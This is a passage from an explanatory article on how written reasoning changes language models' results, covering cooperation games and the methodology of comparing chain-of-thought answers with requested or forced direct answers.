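| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |

All the reasoning models, in the bottom five rows, contributed less than any of the ordinary ones. They also earned less on average, though three earned more than GPT-4o mini. One of o1-mini's justifications was that, without a way to enforce cooperation, contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff".

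But this experiment doesn't test whether asking for reasons makes a model less cooperative, since the prompt asked every model to justify its decisions. The three reasoning-effort settings of o3-mini come closest to a fair test of the amount of reasoning. The model contributed more at higher effort, which contradicts the paper's title. Its payoff still fell, probably because it also punished more. It gave about one punishment for every five rewards at low effort, and almost one for every reward at high effort. The high-effort figures come from a single run, so this pattern needs repeating.

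### Newer models and other games

GPT-4o may also have been an unusual model to start from. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that in a standard one-shot prisoner's dilemma, every one of the nine models except GPT-4o defected (refused to cooperate) essentially every time. If a model already defects whenever it answers directly, reasoning cannot make it cooperate less.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the closest thing to a large replication. Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games. In the ten cooperation games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Who developed a model was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size or whether it was a reasoning model. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time, and its thinking version 26.5%. The thinking and non-thinking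 versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 were within a percentage point of each other.

These small differences don't prove that reasoning is harmless to cooperation. The ordinary models often wrote out reasons too, so most of the comparisons were between two amounts of reasoning. In the comparison between developers, some of the gap between 1.5% and 71.5% may come from the opponents, since many models cooperate only when their opponent does. The smaller models played against each other as well as against fixed strategies, while Claude Opus 4.6 and most of the other leading models played only against fixed strategies.

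Other recent games suggest that reasoning models follow the payoffs and are not simply selfish. In a harmony game, cooperating is best for each player as well as for the group. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated every time in this game, while earlier non-reasoning models did not. The test ran each model only once per condition.

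Reasoning can also lead a model to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if it has reason to expect the other player to choose as it does. In Li and Shirado's version, each player gets 200 points if both give and 100 if both keep. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, prompts specified how similar the other player was to each model. Six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, switching somewhere between 60% and 80%. More reasoning effort made their choices fit a formal model of this argument better.

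Payoffs don't fully explain why models fail to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied tasks in which an agent lost nothing by helping another. OpenAI's o3 still held back information, and its written thoughts were full of words such as "leverage" and "bargaining position", although the task had no market and no money. GPT-4.1 mini almost never reasoned this way, but its groups did badly too, because it lacked the skill to do the task. A group can therefore do badly because its models lack capability or because their strategy doesn't fit the situation.

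Answering without reasons also has a drawback, since the choices can be erratic. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), models played four social dilemmas with and without written reasoning. In some of the games, cooperation varied far more from run to run when the models did not reason.

### One change in behaviour, three verdicts

GPT-4o's shift from contributing 96% of the time to 33% can count as an improvement or a loss. A third standard is how people behave. Affonso cites a review of public goods experiments in which people contributed 37.7% of their points on average. Those games differ from Li and Shirado's, so the last row is only a rough comparison.

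| Standard | Direct answer | 15 reasoning steps | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points given up per game | 48 | 16.5 | better |
| Points added to the group's total per game | 96 | 33 | worse |
| Distance from people's average contribution | 58 points | 5 points | better |

The first two rows follow from the game's rules, under which each contribution lowers the player's score by 50 points and raises the group's total by 100. Both rows are based on the assumption that the other players' choices are fixed, which is reasonable for a single round but not for ten.

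How closely a model resembles people also depends on which behaviour an evaluator compares. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in the experiment the game came from. But people punished more often than they rewarded, and Llama almost never punished. o3-mini at high effort came closest to people in that respect, and it had the lowest payoff of all.

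Which model does better in the last round of a repeated game also depends on the standard, because nobody can punish a player who defects then. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. Defecting in that round earns the player more but the pair less. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round, which is closer to Gemini's rate.

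In these games, the same change in choices counts as a gain under one standard and a loss under another, so a capability threshold at which reasons start to help has no meaning until someone chooses a standard. Li and Shirado's prompts gave the model no goal and described "preferable strategies" as uncertain. To test whether reasoning improves a model's choices in such a game, an evaluator should state in the prompt whose payoff the model is supposed to raise, then score the model on that payoff.

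## How the direct answer is obtained, and what that does to the threshold

Even on a mathematics test, where nobody disputes which answer is better, the measured gain from a rationale depends on how the evaluator gets the direct answer. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning in the "direct" condition. The evaluators had asked for the final answer, shown examples of answers without reasoning, or only posed the question. If a model reasons anyway, its direct score includes part of the benefit that the evaluator is trying to measure.

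### Asking for a bare answer and forcing one

Ariel and colleagues tested each model on every question in three conditions. In the first, the prompt asked the model to reason step by step. In the second, the requested baseline, the prompt asked for only the final answer, but the model could still write up to 1,024 tokens. The third, the forced baseline, used the same prompt as the second, but the researchers opened the answer box at the start of the model's reply and cut the reply off after at most 16 more tokens.

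One question asked what to multiply 10 by in order to divide it by 2/3. When asked for only the answer, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model still explained the rule for dividing by a fraction, used 84 tokens and correctly answered 3/2. When forced to give only the answer, it wrote 10 × 3/2, which is wrong.

The main panel had 29 open models of up to 35 billion parameters from five families. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult logic and language tasks. Small changes in a prompt can change a model's score, so the researchers ran each condition with 24 randomly drawn templates that differed in wording and layout, and averaged the results. They saved a fourth test, HotpotQA, until they had finished the other analyses, to check whether their findings held on new data.

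### Reasoning that nobody asked for

Ariel and colleagues define w as the share of a model's requested answers that run past 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers. On average, w was 43% on GSM8K and MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K it ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others.

A long answer doesn't always contain reasoning. Another model, Claude Opus 5, read a sample of 2,525 requested answers and found a step towards the solution in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, but in at most 1% of the short ones. So w is an upper limit on how often a model reasons.

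The long answers also scored closer to chain-of-thought answers than to forced answers. On the same MATH-500 questions, long answers were correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for chain-of-thought answers and 17.7% for forced answers.

The wording of the request had a large effect on answer length. All the GSM8K answers ran long when the prompt had no instruction about working, and a third still did when it included "Do not show any working under any circumstances". A model's requested score rose when it wrote more long answers, while the average forced score stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six wordings tested. An evaluator could therefore change a model's measured gain by rewording one sentence in the baseline prompt.

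How often a model gives a bare answer also depends on the type of question. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) turned off the reasoning mode of Qwen3-32B and gave it the same questions in three forms. It gave a bare answer to 62.5% of them when it had to say whether a proposed answer was right, 10.5% when it chose from several options, and none when it had to produce the answer itself. Direct scores on mathematics are therefore probably more contaminated by reasoning than direct scores on classification tasks, which would make the advantage of reasoning on mathematics look smaller than it is. On BIG-Bench Hard, Ariel and colleagues found that algorithmic tasks gained more from reasoning than language tasks did, by 14.5 points when the direct answer was requested and 18.2 points when it was forced.

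### A flagship model that seemed to gain little

The most accurate model that Ariel and colleagues tested was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, which they ran with its reasoning mode off. When asked for only the answers to 398 MATH-500 questions, it still wrote long responses to 79% of them. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its score by 2.7 points over these requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced answers.

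A simple calculation accounts for most of the difference. Suppose that a long requested answer is as likely to be right as one written with chain-of-thought prompting, and a short one only as likely as a forced answer. In that case, only the short ones leave room for improvement. The gain over requested answers should then be the gain over forced answers times the share of short answers:

16.0 × (1 − 0.79) = 3.4 points

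This result, which they call the corrected gain, is close to the 2.7 points they measured. Calculating it requires only forced scores and a count of answer lengths, and the lengths can be counted without an answer key.

If the formula holds, unrequested reasoning should not change whether a rationale helps or hurts a model, because multiplying a gain by a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller but can't make it negative. It can still affect a capability threshold by making a real benefit look too small to bother with. For example, a developer who requires a gain of at least 5 points would use chain-of-thought prompting with Qwen4-Max if the gain were measured against forced answers, but not if it were measured against requested ones.

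### Which model gains more

Models differ in w, so the choice of baseline changes how they rank by gain from chain-of-thought prompting. For each pair of models, Ariel and colleagues asked which gained more, first against one baseline and then against the other. The answer reversed for 21% of pairs on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Some of these pairs were nearly tied, but 50 of the 314 MATH-500 pairs whose gains were more than 5 points apart with either baseline also reversed. Changing only the template reversed 4% to 8% of pairs.

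Larger models can have this problem too. When asked for a direct answer, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 wrote a long one on 41% of GSM8K questions, compared with 27% for the 8-billion-parameter version. The 70-billion-parameter model's gain was 60.6 points over forced answers but only 38.8 over requested ones. Mistral's largest model, with 675 billion parameters, almost never wrote a long answer on the same test, and its gain was about 40 points over either baseline.

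On mathematics, correcting the forced gains made them much better at predicting the order of the requested gains. The correction reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs from 84 of 406 to 24 on MATH-500, and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K.

The correction failed on HotpotQA. Many of the correct answers are long names, so a long reply is a poor sign of reasoning, and only 20% of the replies above 16 tokens contained reasoning. Raising the cut-off to 64 tokens didn't help, because it missed 87% of the replies that contained reasoning. The gains were also tiny, so small differences in the baseline reordered the models. On average, accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting was 0.9 points higher than with requested answers and 1.3 points lower than with forced ones.

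Under the formula, unrequested reasoning cannot cause this change of sign. The forced answers were simply about 2 points more accurate than the requested ones. When gains are this close to zero, the apparent threshold may depend on such side effects of the prompt.

### A slope that subtraction creates

Plotting each model's gain against its direct score creates a false downward slope, as noted earlier, because luck in the direct score affects both. Biologists and doctors know the problem from studies of change. In *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*, Fontanari and Santos (2025) give a formula for the slope to expect from chance alone. For language models, the two quantities are:

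- measured direct score = true direct score + error
- measured gain = true gain + error in the score with reasoning − error in the direct score

If the true gain is the same for every model, the expected slope is R − 1, where R is the share of the variation in direct scores that comes from real differences between models. Suppose real differences and chance each give the scores a standard deviation of 5 points, which is what chance adds when a model guesses the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. Then R is 25/(25 + 25), or 0.5, and the slope is −0.5, so each additional point of direct accuracy seems to reduce the gain by half a point even though reasoning helps every model equally.

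Using different templates for capability and gain, as Ariel and colleagues did, removes this error. But more templates would not remove a second link between the two, which arises because some models reliably reason more than others when asked for a bare answer. Suppose two models both score 30% when forced to answer without reasoning and 80% with chain-of-thought prompting. One never reasons when asked for a bare answer, so it scores 30% and gains 50 points from chain-of-thought prompting. The other reasons 60% of the time, so it scores 60% and gains 20. The second model looks more capable and seems to benefit less, even though the two perform equally well when both reason and when neither does.

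### Testing the capability claim

The table shows how much the gain rose for each additional point of capability in the main panel. In the first two columns of slopes, capability is the accuracy of the baseline from which the gain is calculated. The last two use the Epoch Capabilities Index, an outside scale that combines many benchmarks.

| Test | Requested, own accuracy | Forced, own accuracy | Requested, index | Forced, index |
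|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −0.320 | +0.343 | +0.446 | +0.683 |
| MATH-500 | +0.033 | +1.066 | +0.884 | +1.160 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | +0.325 | +0.823 | +0.570 | +1.038 |

In the first two columns, whether more accurate models gain more from reasoning seems to depend on how the direct answer is obtained. On MATH-500, a model with 10 points more accuracy gained about a third of a point more from reasoning when the direct answer was requested, but almost 11 points more when it was forced. On GSM8K, the slopes of gain against accuracy had opposite signs under the two methods. Neither slope differed significantly from zero, but they differed significantly from each other.

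Part of the contrast comes from measuring capability in two different ways. When Ariel and colleagues used requested accuracy to measure capability for both gains, the forced slope on MATH-500 fell from 1.066 to 0.585. With the outside index, the gain rose clearly with capability on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard under both baselines. The requested slopes were still lower than the forced slopes on all three tests, but the difference was statistically clear only on BIG-Bench Hard.

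The outside index is the fairer test because unrequested reasoning in the baseline doesn't directly affect it. It supports the claim that more capable models gained more on these two tests, at least up to 35 billion parameters. Requested answers made that advantage look smaller but didn't eliminate it. The unclear result on GSM8K may be partly a ceiling effect, since half of the models scored above 91% with chain-of-thought prompting.

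The researchers also tested the claim that larger models gain more. They used eight series of models, each from one family and generation, and counted the series in which the gain rose with parameter count.

| Test | Requested baseline | Forced baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| MATH-500 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Forced answers weakened the claim on MATH-500 and strengthened it on BIG-Bench Hard, so neither baseline consistently favours larger models. The counts are also coarse because the 29 models may average fewer than four sizes per series, so one unusual model could change the result for its series.

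The results give little support for a threshold below which reasoning hurts. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the smallest model's score in zero to three of the eight series, depending on the test and the baseline. Most models gained more than 10 points whichever baseline the researchers used. However, the smallest model tested has about 2 billion parameters, so a threshold below that size would not show up in these results.

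### Whether a forced answer is a fair one

A forced baseline prevents written reasoning, but it may also disrupt the model. Lei and colleagues started replies for four models with "The answer is" and an open answer box. This lowered average accuracy on mathematics problems that required the model to produce an answer to 32.8%, from 83.8% when the reply was left open and the reasoning mode was off. Some replies had reasoning inside the answer box, left the box empty, or gave an answer and then revised it. The researchers scored only the first box, so later corrections didn't count.

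Much of that drop probably comes from the loss of reasoning, but results on their yes-or-no questions suggest that some of it has another cause. A strict instruction to answer without reasoning had already cut visible reasoning on those questions to 0.12% of replies, with almost no loss of accuracy. Starting the reply for the model lowered accuracy by another 9 points. The loss of written reasoning can't explain those 9 points, because there was almost none left to remove.

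Ariel and colleagues found much less disruption in the median model, where short requested answers scored within 0.1 points of forced answers to the same questions on MATH-500 and 3.4 points below them on GSM8K. One likely reason is that their prompt had already asked for the answer alone. Lei and colleagues started the model's reply without first asking for an immediate answer, so the model may have been less prepared to give one.

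A few models in the panel did change a great deal, but in the opposite direction. When asked for the answer, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote at length on only 4% of MATH-500 questions and scored 36.2%. It scored 50.7% when the answer was forced, so opening the answer box evidently helped it in some way that had little to do with written reasoning. Leaving this model out of the panel hardly changed the share of pairs that reversed.

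The forced baseline is therefore a better estimate of what a model can do without writing anything before its answer, though it isn't neutral. For what users get when they ask for a bare answer, the requested baseline is the better estimate. A developer who plans to ask for bare answers should compare reasoning with the requested baseline, counting any reasoning the model writes unasked as part of that baseline.

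### The falling value of "think step by step"

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* that the gains from step-by-step prompts are rarely worth the extra time. They tested eight models on 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, asking each question 25 times in each condition. Ariel and colleagues cite this Wharton School report for the claim that step-by-step prompts help most with models that don't reason unprompted, which are often older or smaller.

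Five of the models were not reasoning models. Compared with the instruction "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking", the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.4% for GPT-4o mini. The baseline only requested a direct answer, as in Wu and colleagues' clinical study, so some of the direct answers may have contained reasoning. The measured gains could therefore be too low, by an amount that differs between models. The multiple-choice format probably limited the problem.

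Meincke and colleagues also compared the step-by-step prompt with the question alone. When given only the question, the models usually wrote brief reasoning before answering. A small gain over these answers means that the instruction is mostly redundant, but it is little evidence of how much the reasoning itself helps. Meincke and colleagues similarly warn that asking for a direct answer can hurt performance by preventing reasoning that would otherwise occur.

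Among the three reasoning models, the step-by-step prompt raised accuracy by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and lowered it by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. As with the reasoning models in the clinical study, these figures measure only the effect of asking for a second round of reasoning.

The report therefore supports the conclusion that telling a recent model to think step by step often adds little. It doesn't show that stronger models benefit less from reasoning. Among the ordinary models, GPT-4o mini gained the least, although the claim that smaller models benefit more would suggest a larger gain.

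Examples in the prompt can cause the same confusion in reverse. When Ariel and colleagues put five solved GSM8K questions with bare answers before the real question, accuracy fell by 5.67 points when the answer was requested but rose by 2.87 points when it was forced. The examples also cut the share of requested answers that were long from 43.7% to 4.0%, so they seem to have lowered accuracy by stopping the models from reasoning unasked. This suggests that the direct scores from 2022 include little unrequested reasoning, because Wei and colleagues put examples with bare answers in their prompts.

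### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

A model can improve gradually at each step of a problem while its score on the whole problem rises abruptly. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many abilities of large models seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers chose to measure them. For example, when they scored addition by how much of the sequence of digits a model predicted correctly, the improvement with size became gradual, as Quanta Magazine reported.

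The same effect can make a threshold for reasoning look sharper than it is. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and a rationale succeeds only if all five are right. The numbers below are invented.

| Accuracy on each step | Score with a rationale | Direct score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.8% | 10% | −2.2 |
| 70% | 16.8% | 12% | +4.8 |
| 80% | 32.8% | 14% | +18.8 |
| 90% | 59.0% | 16% | +43.0 |

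The gain goes from slightly negative to very large, although accuracy on each step rises by the same amount from one row to the next. The change of sign matters to anyone who needs the final answer, but it depends on the number of steps, which is five here. On three-step problems, the model in the top row would score 21.6% with a rationale. If its direct score were still 10%, it would gain more than 11 points.

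Researchers still disagree about how many sudden improvements this explains. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy with the probability a model gave to the correct answer, and found that scores on two sets of exam questions still began to rise only after the model had become good enough at predicting text. But a survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), describes a later analysis by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. These studies examined scores rather than the gain from a rationale, so they can't establish whether that gain has a threshold.

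The choice of pass mark can turn a gain into a loss. Meincke and colleagues counted how many questions a model got right in all 25 attempts. By that measure, the step-by-step prompt made Gemini 1.5 Pro 17.2% worse, although its average accuracy improved. If a model slips from 25 correct attempts to 24 on an easy question, its average on that question falls by only 4 percentage points, but the question no longer counts as correct. A user who needs the right answer every time and one who cares about the average could reasonably disagree about whether to use the prompt.

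Simpler scoring faults can also distort a measured gain. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that common test programs for GSM8K took the last number in a response as the answer, even when the model had boxed its answer earlier. This lowered the scores of models that reasoned without worked examples. After the researchers corrected the fault, worked examples no longer improved the strongest models' scores.

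Length limits have a similar effect. In Ariel and colleagues' tests, one Qwen3.5 model scored 96.3% on GSM8K when prompted to reason and 55.3% with its built-in reasoning mode on. In that mode, 42.2% of its responses reached the 30,720-token limit before they were finished.

### When reasoning can't be switched off

According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer allow reasoning to be switched off. An evaluator can ask such a model for a bare answer or, where the developer allows it, write the opening words of its reply. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed developers' documentation, reports that under Anthropic's adaptive setting the model determines when and how much it reasons. OpenAI gives users a summary of the reasoning and its token count, but not the full text. Because a short visible answer may follow a long hidden rationale,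 an evaluator who calculates w for these models should include the hidden tokens.

Models are also getting better at solving problems without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this to lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction, after initial training. Some changes to model design also improved this ability. If direct answers improve for this reason, the gain from written reasoning on a fixed test will shrink, even when the evaluator prevents the model from writing any reasoning before its direct answer.

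A strong model may therefore gain little from chain-of-thought prompting for at least two reasons. It may already reason in its direct answer, or it may no longer need to write the steps down. Both applied to Qwen4-Max. On a sample of 100 MATH-500 questions, it scored 83.9% with forced answers, while the open models' median on the full set was 22.3%. Chain-of-thought prompting still raised its score to 98.9%. It scored 95.5% when direct answers were only requested, so using that score as the baseline would have hidden most of the gain.

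### What a comparison needs to report

A reader can judge a claim about which models benefit from reasons only if the evaluator reports several things besides the gain:

- The exact request for a direct answer, whether the evaluator started the reply, and the length limit in each condition.
- The share of direct answers that ran long, for each model, along with any hidden reasoning tokens. Where correct answers can be long, as on HotpotQA, someone also has to read a sample. Having a model read the samples for Ariel and colleagues' study cost $12.64.
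- Both scores behind the gain, with separate counts for wrong answers, unreadable answers and answers that the limit cut off.
- A measure of capability that comes from a different test, or at least from different prompts.
- Results from several wordings of the prompt, with the uncertainty in each gain. A claim about a threshold also needs the sign of the gain on each side, because a rising slope doesn't show that weak models lose anything.

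The baseline should match how the developer will use the models. Ariel and colleagues calculated the loss from a mismatch for a team that can use chain-of-thought prompting on only a third of its models. If the team chose those models by their gains over forced answers but then asked the others for the final answer, it lost 13.08 points per chosen model on MATH-500 compared with choosing by the matching baseline. With the opposite mistake, it lost between 2.42 and 3.00 points on the three main tests. A team that doesn't yet know which kind of direct answer it will use can split a trial of 100 questions evenly between the two. On all four tests, this gave a smaller worst-case loss than using either baseline alone.
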